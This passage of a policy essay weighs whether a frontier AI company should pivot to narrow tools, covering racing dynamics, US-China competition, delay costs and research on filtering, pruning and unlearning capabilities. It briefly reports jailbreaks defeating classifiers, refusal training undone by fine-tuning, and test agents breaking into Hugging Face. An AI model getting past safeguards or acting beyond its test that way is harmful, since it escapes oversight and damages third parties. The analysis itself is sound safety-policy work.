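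Modest indirect effects can therefore outweigh the direct one, and they can either slow rivals down or speed them up. A rival that feared falling behind Anthropic might slow down if Anthropic left, and Amodei's admission that leading accelerates the field makes this plausible. But the rival might also raise more money by promising investors the market Anthropic had abandoned.

The prospects for a law are also uncertain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei prefers rules that let development continue, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. A company that had already pivoted could support the ban without asking for an exemption. But legislators might listen to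 it less once its knowledge of frontier models was out of date.

### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose four developers each supply a quarter of frontier progress, and if any one left, the other three would replace 80% of its work. Each calculates that leaving would slow progress by only 5%, so all four stay. If all four left, nobody would replace their work and frontier progress would stop. The 80% replacement rate is a prediction about what the other three will do, and it is high partly because each of them has made the same calculation.

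Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each player would gain by breaking the promise. They need an outside party, such as a government, that can punish them for breaking it.

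The situation may be less bleak if developers believe that racing could kill everyone. Each would then prefer to stop if it knew the others would, and would continue only for fear of being left behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable information about what the others are doing could be enough to make them all stop. Many employees of rival companies signed the letter, which suggests that at least some people in the industry see their position this way. Investors who expect large profits may see it as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

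Developers can also disagree about who is careful. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggests why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. It might think that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it, and only 60% if somebody else does. Suppose Anthropic has a one in four chance of getting there first. By staying, it produces an overall chance of

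0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%

If it leaves, the chance falls to 60%. Leaving would be worthwhile only if it raised the rivals' odds by more than five percentage points, perhaps by frightening them or making a law more likely.

The reasoning is sound given the numbers, but OpenAI could do the same calculation with the names reversed. The two companies can't both be the safer one, and each has a financial interest in believing it is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

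These points show that "somebody else would build it" is a reason to want a rule that binds everybody, though they don't show that a careful company ought to leave the frontier on its own. A company that sincerely makes the argument should support such a rule. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, which suggests that he might accept a universal one, but he also calls it undesirable, for reasons that would apply even if everyone joined.

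### The United States and China

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei thinks democracies must stay ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to prevent the theft of American models and their unauthorised distillation, which means training other models on their outputs. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins".

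Amodei estimates that America's lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept working at the same speed, a complete halt in the United States would erase a nine-month lead in nine months. But if one company's exit slowed American progress by 5%, that lead would shrink by about 0.05 months per month, and China would take 15 years to catch up.

Competition with China is a much stronger objection to a national halt than to one company's pivot. It is also hard to argue both that a company's exit would achieve nothing and that it would let China win. If American rivals replace nearly all the lost work, the exit hardly slows the United States, so China gains little. If they replace none of it, American progress slows by 25% in the same example and China catches up in three years, but the exit has also slowed the frontier a great deal.

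Catching up may also be easier than taking the lead. A follower can copy methods that already work, and can distil a rival's models if the rival fails to prevent it. If Chinese developers depend on these shortcuts, an American slowdown would slow them too. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says if it is measured by how far China would push the frontier on its own after such a slowdown. He believes the United States could manage the risk.

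The danger of losing the lead is harder to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Military domination also depends on factories, energy, alliances and much else, so a slightly better model doesn't guarantee it. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, Bauschard questions whether the United States would still control it, and a country that won the race but lost control of its AI would have gained little.

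The obvious way to get a halt or a common slowdown is an agreement with China. The White House has taken a small step toward one by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Salib's argument conflicts with Amodei's plan, which seeks China's cooperation while trying to keep the American lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

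Tone may also matter in talks between the United States and China. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter by Falcucci to *The Straits Times*, recommends starting from what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they discussed limits on nuclear weapons. A pivot by a leading American company might help such talks, because it would be harder to dismiss as a trick to stay ahead. But a Chinese negotiator could point out that several other American companies were still racing.

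### The lives lost to delay

Amodei came to AI from biology, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, every year of delay harms people AI could have cured, even though nobody can name them in advance. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, add that slower progress could postpone abundant robotic labour. They still want the government to prepare now for a possible slowdown, using policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

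In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much risk would be worth accepting to develop superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

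In his simplest model, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

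It also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of expected life count as about 18, and 1,400 years as about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%. Most people would tolerate far less risk from a new medicine, but a dying patient, like the one in Bostrom's analogy, has reason to accept more.

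Waiting can make the launch safer. Suppose launching today would carry a 20% risk, and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year would then lower the risk by four percentage points. But if life expectancy is 40 years and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of people die each year, and 80% of them would have survived the launch. About 2% of people would therefore lose their lives because of the delay. Each further year of waiting brings a smaller gain in safety, so the best time to launch in this example is after about three years. If research removed only a twentieth of the risk each year, launching at once would be better.

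In Bostrom's results, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Under many of his assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A pivot would stop work before AGI is reached and set no date for resuming it.

The constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, less than 1% of the world's population, because most people are not close to death. With the actual rate, the example above favours waiting seven or eight years.

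The calculation also covers only people who are alive now. If everyone died, all future generations would be lost too, and someone who cares about them would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk. Bostrom acknowledges this, citing his earlier work, in which even very long delays could be justified from that perspective. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also warns that the paper leaves out considerations that matter for the best overall timing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and would presumably benefit from rejuvenation, responds in *full speed ahead* that he finds arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

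A single company's pivot would have only a limited effect on the speed of progress, so the number of deaths it caused through delay would be limited too. A five-week delay would correspond to roughly 6 million deaths if superintelligence ended all death immediately, and to far fewer on any realistic assumption. Someone who thinks rivals would completely replace the company can't also blame it for those deaths. Some of the benefit might not be delayed at all, since the company would be building medical tools in the meantime.

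### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the choice between racing towards superintelligence and retreating from it. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. In their view, there is no threshold at which the next general model escapes human control, so a pivot would give up useful systems to prevent something that wouldn't happen anyway.

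They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of applications and from adoption by people and organisations. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but a hospital may need years to test a product, change its procedures and train its staff. They expect people to remain in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. Like advocates of Tool AI, they call AI a tool that people can and should control, but they think this requires neither a technical breakthrough nor drastic government intervention.

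For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital with good backups can restore its records after a cyberattack, whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent. They argue that restrictions meant to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its real dangers, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies.

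Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Large companies' use of agents has grown faster than any measurable effect on profits, as we would expect if diffusion were slow. The Hugging Face attack was also a partial success for resilience. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, and the economic damage was small.

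But slow adoption didn't hold back the attack. The agents were in a test at one company when they broke into another, and no hospital or bank had to install them first. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He may be wrong, but defences that stopped the agents of July 2026 might not stop their successors. If AI speeds up AI research, attackers' methods could improve in months while most organisations still take years to improve their defences.

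Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as the median outcome and don't give probabilities for the alternatives. A reader could accept it as the most likely future and still think that a 10% chance of something much worse justifies giving up some general capability. Rejecting a pivot on their grounds also requires believing that the worse outcomes are very unlikely, or that resilience would be enough to survive them.

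## Whether a capable system can be made narrow and kept narrow

A company that stopped building general models would need another way to make good tools, because developers now usually make a model for one domain by fine-tuning a general one (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025). Their paper, *On the creation of narrow AI*, also points out that the best systems at mathematics and coding know about Roman history and home cooking. Fine-tuning improves a model at the chosen task but leaves most of its other abilities in place, so the specialised model is still not narrow.

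A developer can make a narrow system by training a new model on data from one domain, or by filtering unwanted subjects out of a broader training set. It can also start with a finished general model and cut parts out of it (pruning), train it to lose particular skills (unlearning), or train a smaller model to imitate it on chosen tasks (distillation). The last three methods require a general model, so a pivot that relied on them would depend on the kind of system it was meant to replace.

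### Training on one domain from the start

Training from scratch works where a domain supplies enough data of its own. Michaud and colleagues note that driverless cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Neither do the protein language models that Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). The largest had 3 billion weights. Such a model needs no safeguards against writing software or sending emails, because its training data contains no written language.

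Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this approach can fail. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether certain positions contain an odd or an even number of 1s. In their main experiment, the string has 64 positions, and each of four simple tasks depends on its own set of four, which the network has to discover. A few extra bits at the front indicate which task to solve. When these bits select all four tasks at once, they form a composite task, in which the network must determine whether all 16 positions together contain an odd or an even number of 1s.

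Suppose the four sets contain 1011, 0011, 1000 and 1110. They have three, two, one and three 1s, so their answers are "odd", "even", "odd" and "odd". A network that has learned the simple tasks can solve the composite one by counting the "odd" answers. There are three, so the composite answer is "odd". Counting the 1s directly gives the same result, since the 16 positions contain nine of them.

A network that trains only on the composite task has to find all 16 positions without this help. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

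The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. When the researchers trained on the composite task alone, none of the 40 networks learned it within two billion examples, even though every example now showed the skill they wanted. Networks with two internal layers also learned the composite task faster than networks with one, which is consistent with an early layer solving the simple tasks and a later one combining the answers.

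A similar effect may help explain why broad training produces such good specialists. A coding model might need ordinary language to understand what a program is for, and some arithmetic to check it. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that they don't know how strong the effect is in real domains. Their broader training set also contained only the four skills that the composite task required. The result therefore supports training on a skill's prerequisites, which need not include unrelated subjects such as home cooking. But nobody has a list of the prerequisites for designing a drug or writing an operating system, and a developer who trains on everything doesn't have to make one.

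### Cutting down a general model

To prune a network, a developer switches off one part at a time, measures how much worse the network gets at the chosen task, and deletes the parts that matter least. Brief further training then repairs some of the damage. This would easily produce a narrow model if each skill had its own part of the network.

Pruning a network to keep one skill often fails to remove others completely. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of odd-or-even tasks, then pruned them to keep only one. Even after pruning as much as they could without losing the family they wanted, they could often recover some of the other. How entangled the two families were depended on the network's random initial weights. But when they added a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero while the network trained on the wanted task, they could not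 recover the unwanted family at any level of pruning.

They found a similar problem in Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta that they pruned to predict Python code. After some further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had evidently not found a separate set of Python neurons to keep. Other skills may be easier to locate. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces some skills to particular parts of the attention mechanism, called heads, and reports that disabling those heads can remove the skills.

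Distillation trains a new, smaller "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that the general "teacher" model gives, using only examples from the chosen domain. This avoids the search for the right parts of the general model. In principle the student should not acquire the teacher's unwanted skills, but it has to learn the domain from scratch, using only the teacher's outputs.

In tests by Michaud and colleagues, pruning was more efficient than distillation. Pruned networks needed less data than distilled ones to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, and they could be smaller. For Python, pruning Llama-3.2-1B also required much less data than distilling a model of the same size from the larger Llama-3.1-8B or training one from scratch. This is partly to be expected, because a pruned model keeps much of what it learned in its original training, and the comparison doesn't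 count that training.

The researchers call the result tentative, and they did not tune the training settings for each model size. They also tested their Python models only on predicting Python. The pruned models may have kept many other abilities, so the experiment shows how to make a small specialist model efficiently but not whether that model is narrow.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter a subject out of the training data if they know in advance that they don't want a model to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without documents related to biological threats. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used in the last part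 of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that could restore them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on the forbidden subject, scoring at chance in the stricter of two test formats, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. But the test used harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the models were weak even for their time, so we can't be sure that filtering would remove dangerous knowledge from a frontier model as cleanly.

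Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. An unfiltered model could match the grasp of medical text of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use in frontier models. The model filtered word by word did slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep.

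That small loss points to a larger problem when harmful and useful subjects overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can remove a harmful skill that is closely intertwined with a useful one, such as attacking computers and defending them. Another open question is whether a model can acquire a dangerous ability from harmless data. Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A developer finds out how much harm such errors do only after training a model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

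A model that knows everything except medicine is still a general model. A developer pivoting to bounded systems would want roughly the reverse, a model that knows medicine and little else, and would have to discard most of its data instead of 8%. That would amount to training from scratch on one domain, which brings back the problem of missing prerequisites.

### Removing skills after training

Unlearning methods train a finished model to fail at chosen tasks while still doing well at others. They need little compute, but they tend to hide a skill instead of removing it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two models of 100 million weights, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same, even on Korean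 text. But after 500 steps of Korean training, the bilingual model had relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

They then trained a blank network to imitate the same English-only model. This network behaved like the bilingual model that had been taught to forget Korean, but it learned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never known any. Two models can therefore give the same answers while only one has the skill stored in its weights, and testing their answers would not reveal which.

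This suggests a way to make unlearning last. A developer can suppress the unwanted skill in a general model, and then distil that model into a blank one, which copies the behaviour without the hidden skill. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of starting from nothing:

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN

Here w stands for the suppressed model's weights, N for random numbers like those in an untrained network, and β for the size of the noise. The model is unchanged if α is 0 and completely replaced by noise if α and β are both 1. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed one. A larger α made the unlearning last longer, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest settings, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60 to 80% as much computation as that retraining.

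Gemma-2-2B, a general model from Google with about 2 billion weights, was a harder test. The method made the model slower to relearn hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by almost 5%. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. A company with the full data set might do better, but it would pay much more.

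Skills may be easier to remove if the developer decides before training where to put them. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved some weights for biology. Articles that were clearly about biology could change only the reserved weights, and the model learned other subjects with those weights switched off. Text that a classifier couldn't label confidently could change any of the model's weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, and the model lost most of its biology. Training this way took about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. Skills therefore become entangled by default, and a developer can reduce this only in models it hasn't trained yet.

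### How much training brings a skill back

With all these methods, somebody could still train the missing skill back in. *Deep Ignorance* and several later experiments measured how much additional training this took. *DETER* (2026) adds another method, suppression during pretraining, in which some training steps push the model away from medical text.

| Experiment | Largest model | How the researchers kept the skill out | Further training on the missing subject |
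|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Filtering | Substantial resistance up to 305 million tokens, the longest test |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | Unlearning | Skill back after 13 million tokens |
| | | Filtering | Back after 85 to 92 million |
| | | Reserved weights | Back after 92 million |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion weights | Filtering | Back after 0.1 million tokens |
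| | | Suppression during pretraining | Back after 2.1 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights (proteins) | Filtering | Back within 1.4 billion tokens |

The figures are hard to compare across experiments because the subjects, the models and the definition of regaining a skill all differ. Filtering looks nearly a thousand times more durable in one experiment than in another. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. Shilov and colleagues found that a model that had never learned the skill needed about seven times as much training to acquire it as one that had unlearned it. Rathi and Radford found a factor of 13 for their word-by-word filter.

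Still, these are small amounts of training. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are less than 0.06% of what the model had already been trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing that filter would now cost less than $100 in computing, and they restored their own largest protein model for less than $80. Their estimates assume the right data are available. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the real obstacle, since the harmless stand-in they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. For proteins, though, most of the relevant sequences are already public.

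A developer that has pivoted doesn't face this obstacle, because it knows what data it filtered out, probably still has a copy, and owns more than enough chips to retrain on it. Gaps in a model's knowledge can therefore hold back a customer or someone who steals the model for a while, but they do little to constrain the company that created the gaps.

A model trained on a single domain should be much harder to broaden than a general model that lacks one domain. A general model that lacks medicine can already read and reason, so it has most of what it needs to learn medicine. A protein model has never learned any language, so turning it into a general assistant would amount to training a new general model. However, single-domain training may be impossible for skills with broad prerequisites.

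### Limits in the weights and limits in the product

A company can also sell a narrow product with a general model inside. A legal assistant might answer only questions about contracts because its instructions limit it to them, because a classifier blocks everything else, or because the interface has only a few buttons. The model's weights still contain the same knowledge of chemistry. These limits disappear if somebody copies the weights and runs them without the surrounding software, and the company can lift them by changing a setting.

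Even if the company keeps the weights private, users may get past its classifiers with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat safeguards, which Rathi and Radford say are easy to find. Training a model to refuse certain requests is an intermediate case. It changes the weights, but so superficially that a little further training can undo it, so in practice it protects a copied model hardly better than a block in the interface would.

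A company can repair limits in the product in a day and apply different ones to different customers, whereas a mistake in the training data may require a new model. Product limits can also work together with filtered training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had not learned the forbidden biology, but they could use it when given a document that explained it. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a weakness in models that anyone can download. For models that stay on a company's servers, they suggest making use of it by letting the model consult a restricted library when it works for a trusted user. But an unrestricted search tool could fill many of the gaps that the filter created.

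Autonomy is harder than breadth to limit through a model's weights, because the loop that makes the model an agent is part of the surrounding product. Filtering training data may not remove a model's own tendency to pursue goals either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, and fails on general tendencies. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes found the resulting models easier to manipulate. Goal-seeking looks more like a tendency than a set of facts, so changing how the model learns, as Bengio proposes, seems more promising here than filtering its training data.

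### Who would keep the general models

Narrow tools often depend on general models even when they aren't built from one. Rathi and Radford trained small models from scratch to find medical words, and these outperformed a larger general language model. But the pair used Google's Gemma 2 and Anthropic's Claude to label the training examples. O'Brien and colleagues likewise used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, to write the list of terms for their filter. A toolmaker without any general model would have to pay people to do this work.

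None of this requires a new general model. The researchers pruned, distilled and questioned existing models, and the frontier models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones they used. A company that pivoted today could make narrow tools from its current models for years, and could keep each tool up to date by training it on new results in its own field.

How good those tools could become is less certain. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the ones it wants and keep improving them. If it is closer to a single general method of solving problems, a narrow system may never match a general one, and each new generation of tools would need a better general model as its source. The company's engineers would have a good reason to ask for one more general training run.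 Existing experiments can't settle this. Researchers could often separate skills in the artificial networks with some effort, but nobody has extracted a frontier model's ability in one field and left the rest behind.

Some general models will remain available whatever the leading developers do, because the weights of Llama and Gemma are public and no one can recall every copy. The most capable models are still private, and the simplest arrangement is for each company to keep its own weights. This suits the toolmakers, but each company would still have everything it needs to return to general work.

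A public body or a consortium could hold the models instead. Methods such as reserved weights would help, because they produce two versions of a model from one training run. Maiwald and colleagues mention that a developer could offer the version with the dangerous skill only to trusted users. The custodian could go further and release only narrow versions. It would have to do any pruning itself, since pruning requires the weights. It could support distillation by sending toolmakers a teacher model's answers, but it would have to monitor their requests, because a toolmaker who collected answers in enough different fields could use them to train another general model.

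## How much of AI's benefit bounded systems could deliver

Aguirre's proposal depends on the claim that people could get most of what they want from AGI without building it. Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, goes further in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He expects domain-specific systems with real limits on their autonomy to deliver "almost all the benefits of AI", but offers no calculation to support this. Nobody can compare tools with an AGI that doesn't exist yet, but the record of specialised systems can be compared with that of today's general models.

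### Proteins and medicines

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence alone, and two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), this lets researchers map how a possible medicine might attach to its target.

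Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021, has since built a drug design engine called IsoDDE, which also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. In February 2026 the company claimed that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* points out that nobody has independently replicated the company's results.

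Medicines have taken longer than predicted. Hassabis once expected Isomorphic's drugs to enter clinical trials by the end of 2025, but CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported in January 2026 that he had moved the date to the end of 2026. In mid-November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $5 billion, reported positive preclinical results and described its first programmes as still moving "towards clinical trials".

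Other companies are further along. Insilico Medicine is testing rentosertib, a pill for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one AI program picked out a protein called TNIK as the target, and another generated and refined a molecule to block it. The trial's lead investigator says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

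In an earlier trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day could forcefully breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The trial had only 71 patients, split between several doses and a placebo, so each group was small. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the drug to the first patient in a year-long trial that aims to recruit 320 people (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Even if all goes well, approval will take three to four years.

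The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In two large trials, Takeda (2026) found that about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo and about 30% on an older pill. Takeda expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in early 2027.

BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* credits AI with designing the drug, but the head of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, says "first AI-approved drug" isn't the term he would use. Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which recounts this dispute, adds that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The AI label hardly matters to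 someone assessing Tool AI, because a physics simulation that ranks compounds is a narrow tool with or without it.

Most drugs fail after the design stage. According to FDA figures quoted in the tracker, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% the second, and 25 to 30% the third. If 100 drugs enter trials, 70 reach the second phase, 23 reach the third, and six or seven pass it. Choosing better targets could help a lot. If it raised the success rate in the second phase from 33% to 50%, nine or ten drugs would pass all three. Software that only found molecules faster would not change the success rates or the length of the trials.

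An AGI would have to wait for the same clinical trials, because doctors can only learn what a pill does over a year by giving it to people for a year. AGI's advantage over good specialised tools may therefore be smaller in medicine than in fields where ideas are the only constraint. It could still be large, because an AGI might draw on all of biology to choose drug targets, run laboratories around the clock and organise many more trials at once. Isomorphic already combines its specialised models with agents that reason about biological systems. A company that gave up such agents would need scientists to do that reasoning.

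### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting offers a cleaner comparison, because the specialised systems compete with a well-established alternative. Conventional forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve physics equations for how each cell will change. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned from about four decades of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and does this 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast.

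*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared GraphCast, a machine-learning model, with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures, each for a particular quantity, altitude and number of days ahead. It produced a forecast in under a minute on one chip. In February 2025 the European Centre added its own machine-learning model to its regular service, alongside the physics-based one.

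The new models still depend on physics-based ones. GraphCast was trained on a reanalysis, in which a physics-based model turns scattered past observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. It was also trained to minimise its average error, which favours smooth forecasts and can understate extremes. Still, GraphCast provides a public benefit even though it only forecasts weather, and building it didn't require AGI.

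### Mathematics

In 2024 mathematics looked like another field for specialized systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step, and its training rewarded proofs that Lean accepted. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

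A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

General models have since gone far beyond school contests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. In the meantime, Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. The scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly explain such a large rise.

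In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), one concerns where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and another claims to prove a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many include proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so it would be premature to count them all as discoveries. Even when Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is important.

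Narrow software such as Lean still has a role in mathematical proof, but that role is now mostly to check proofs that a general model has written. A developer that had abandoned general models after AlphaProof's success would have missed most of the progress that followed.

### Why the fields differ

A clear measure of success can't explain the difference by itself, because mathematics has the clearest measure of any field. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing and is often instant, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Fast, inexpensive checking helps specialised systems such as AlphaProof, but it also lets developers train general models on enormous numbers of problems.

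The format of the task probably matters more. A protein predictor always takes a sequence and returns a shape, and a weather model takes one grid of numbers and returns another. These formats leave out nearly everything else a person might know, so also training the model on history and law would help little. But a mathematical problem is stated in words, and its solution may draw on a field that isn't mentioned in the problem, so breadth is an advantage there.

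| Task | Input and output | How people check the result | Strongest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Amino-acid sequence to shape | Laboratory measurement | Specialised |
| Weather | Present atmosphere to future atmosphere | Observation, within days | Specialised |
| Mathematics | A problem in words to a proof | Lean or expert readers | General |
| Diagnosis | A patient's history to a next test or a diagnosis | Further tests and the patient's progress | General, with a scaffold for medicine |

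Large, orderly data sets also help specialized systems. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive over decades, and GraphCast learned from decades of weather records. Many other problems have no such archive, and a general model can partly make up for this with what it has learned about related subjects.

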